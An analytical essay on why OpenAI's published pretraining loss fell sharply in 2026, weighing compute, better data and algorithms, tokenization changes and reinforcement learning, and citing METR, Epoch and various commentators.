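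Ajeya Cotra and Jean-Stanislas Denain of METR, which independently evaluates AI models, fitted a kinked line to these values in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. METR later put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even a fourfold speedup is a much sharper change than anyone has found in the compute records.

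Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and started improving again with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5 was an exception, with a loss close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. This fits the view that OpenAI's pretraining stalled after GPT-4 and that most of the progress came from post-training.

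Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect loss per token if the figures do not correct for it. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact. The blog calls this unlikely but notes that OpenAI acknowledges that it has little test data.

A steep fall in loss could come from more compute, better algorithms, better data or all three. gw (2026), a LessWrong commenter, argues in *gw's Shortform* that METR should have considered an ordinary explanation. In this explanation, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had far more chips available than its previous runs had used. The first result would be the model that OpenAI called Spud, from around March 2026. Progress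 would have paused and then caught up, and the steep part of the curve would not continue at the same rate. This is a guess based on public remarks and release dates, but it explains both the flat years and the steep ones.

Converting the loss into compute shows how much depends on one uncertain record. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and a later model reached about 0.76. GPT-4.5 was at 0.876. Suppose that loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and that OpenAI's methods were the same throughout:

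| Estimate for GPT-4.5 | Compute relative to GPT-4 | Fall in loss for ten times the compute | Compute needed to reach 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4e25 FLOP (test scores) | 3x | 0.07 | about 3e27 FLOP |
| 2.6e26 FLOP (hardware) | 12x | 0.03 | about 1e30 FLOP |

Colossus 2 could perform 3e27 FLOP in about two months, so if the lower figure for GPT-4.5 is right, compute alone might explain the fall. The same site would need more than 50 years to perform 1e30 FLOP, so if the higher figure is right, most of the improvement must have come from better methods. The hardware estimate has more support, which favors better methods as the explanation. But GPT-4.5 may have been an inefficient run, as gw's account suggests, and then both rows would overstate the compute that OpenAI needed later.

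Pretraining methods have improved too much to ignore. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed 1e19 FLOP, better data had the same effect on benchmark scores as 12 times more compute, and better model designs and training methods had the same effect as 3.7 times more. If the two gains multiply, together they are equivalent to compute growing about 1.9x a year.

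That rate might be higher at the frontier. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes methods that help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, mixture-of-experts designs save 10% at 1e20 FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 1e25 FLOP. When a developer adopts such a method while scaling up, part of the gain requires both the method and the extra compute, so there is no single correct way to divide that part between them.

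Loss also doesn't reflect the compute used for reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes. A developer could multiply its post-training compute many times without changing its loss curve. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's lead in capability over GPT-4o, which has almost the same loss, to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight models, capability at a given loss has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%).

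According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years. If the whole industry had sharply increased its pretraining compute in 2026, the two companies' loss curves should have changed more similarly. The difference suggests that at least part of OpenAI's acceleration was specific to OpenAI.

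Capability scores don't settle the question either. METR's own index and the Epoch Capabilities Index show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning. Progress in that skill could raise scores while loss stayed flat, and slower progress in it could hide a later improvement in pretraining.

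The earlier speed-up in capability, around the arrival of reasoning models, appeared on three of the four measures that Epoch AI tested. The exception was the measure based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. But the speed-up in capability came while the training compute of the best models was probably growing slowly, so an acceleration in capability is not evidence of an acceleration in compute.

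OpenAI and Anthropic would need to publish the training compute for each point on their loss curves before outsiders could separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Even rounded figures would help, since the two estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of four and lead to opposite conclusions about 2026.
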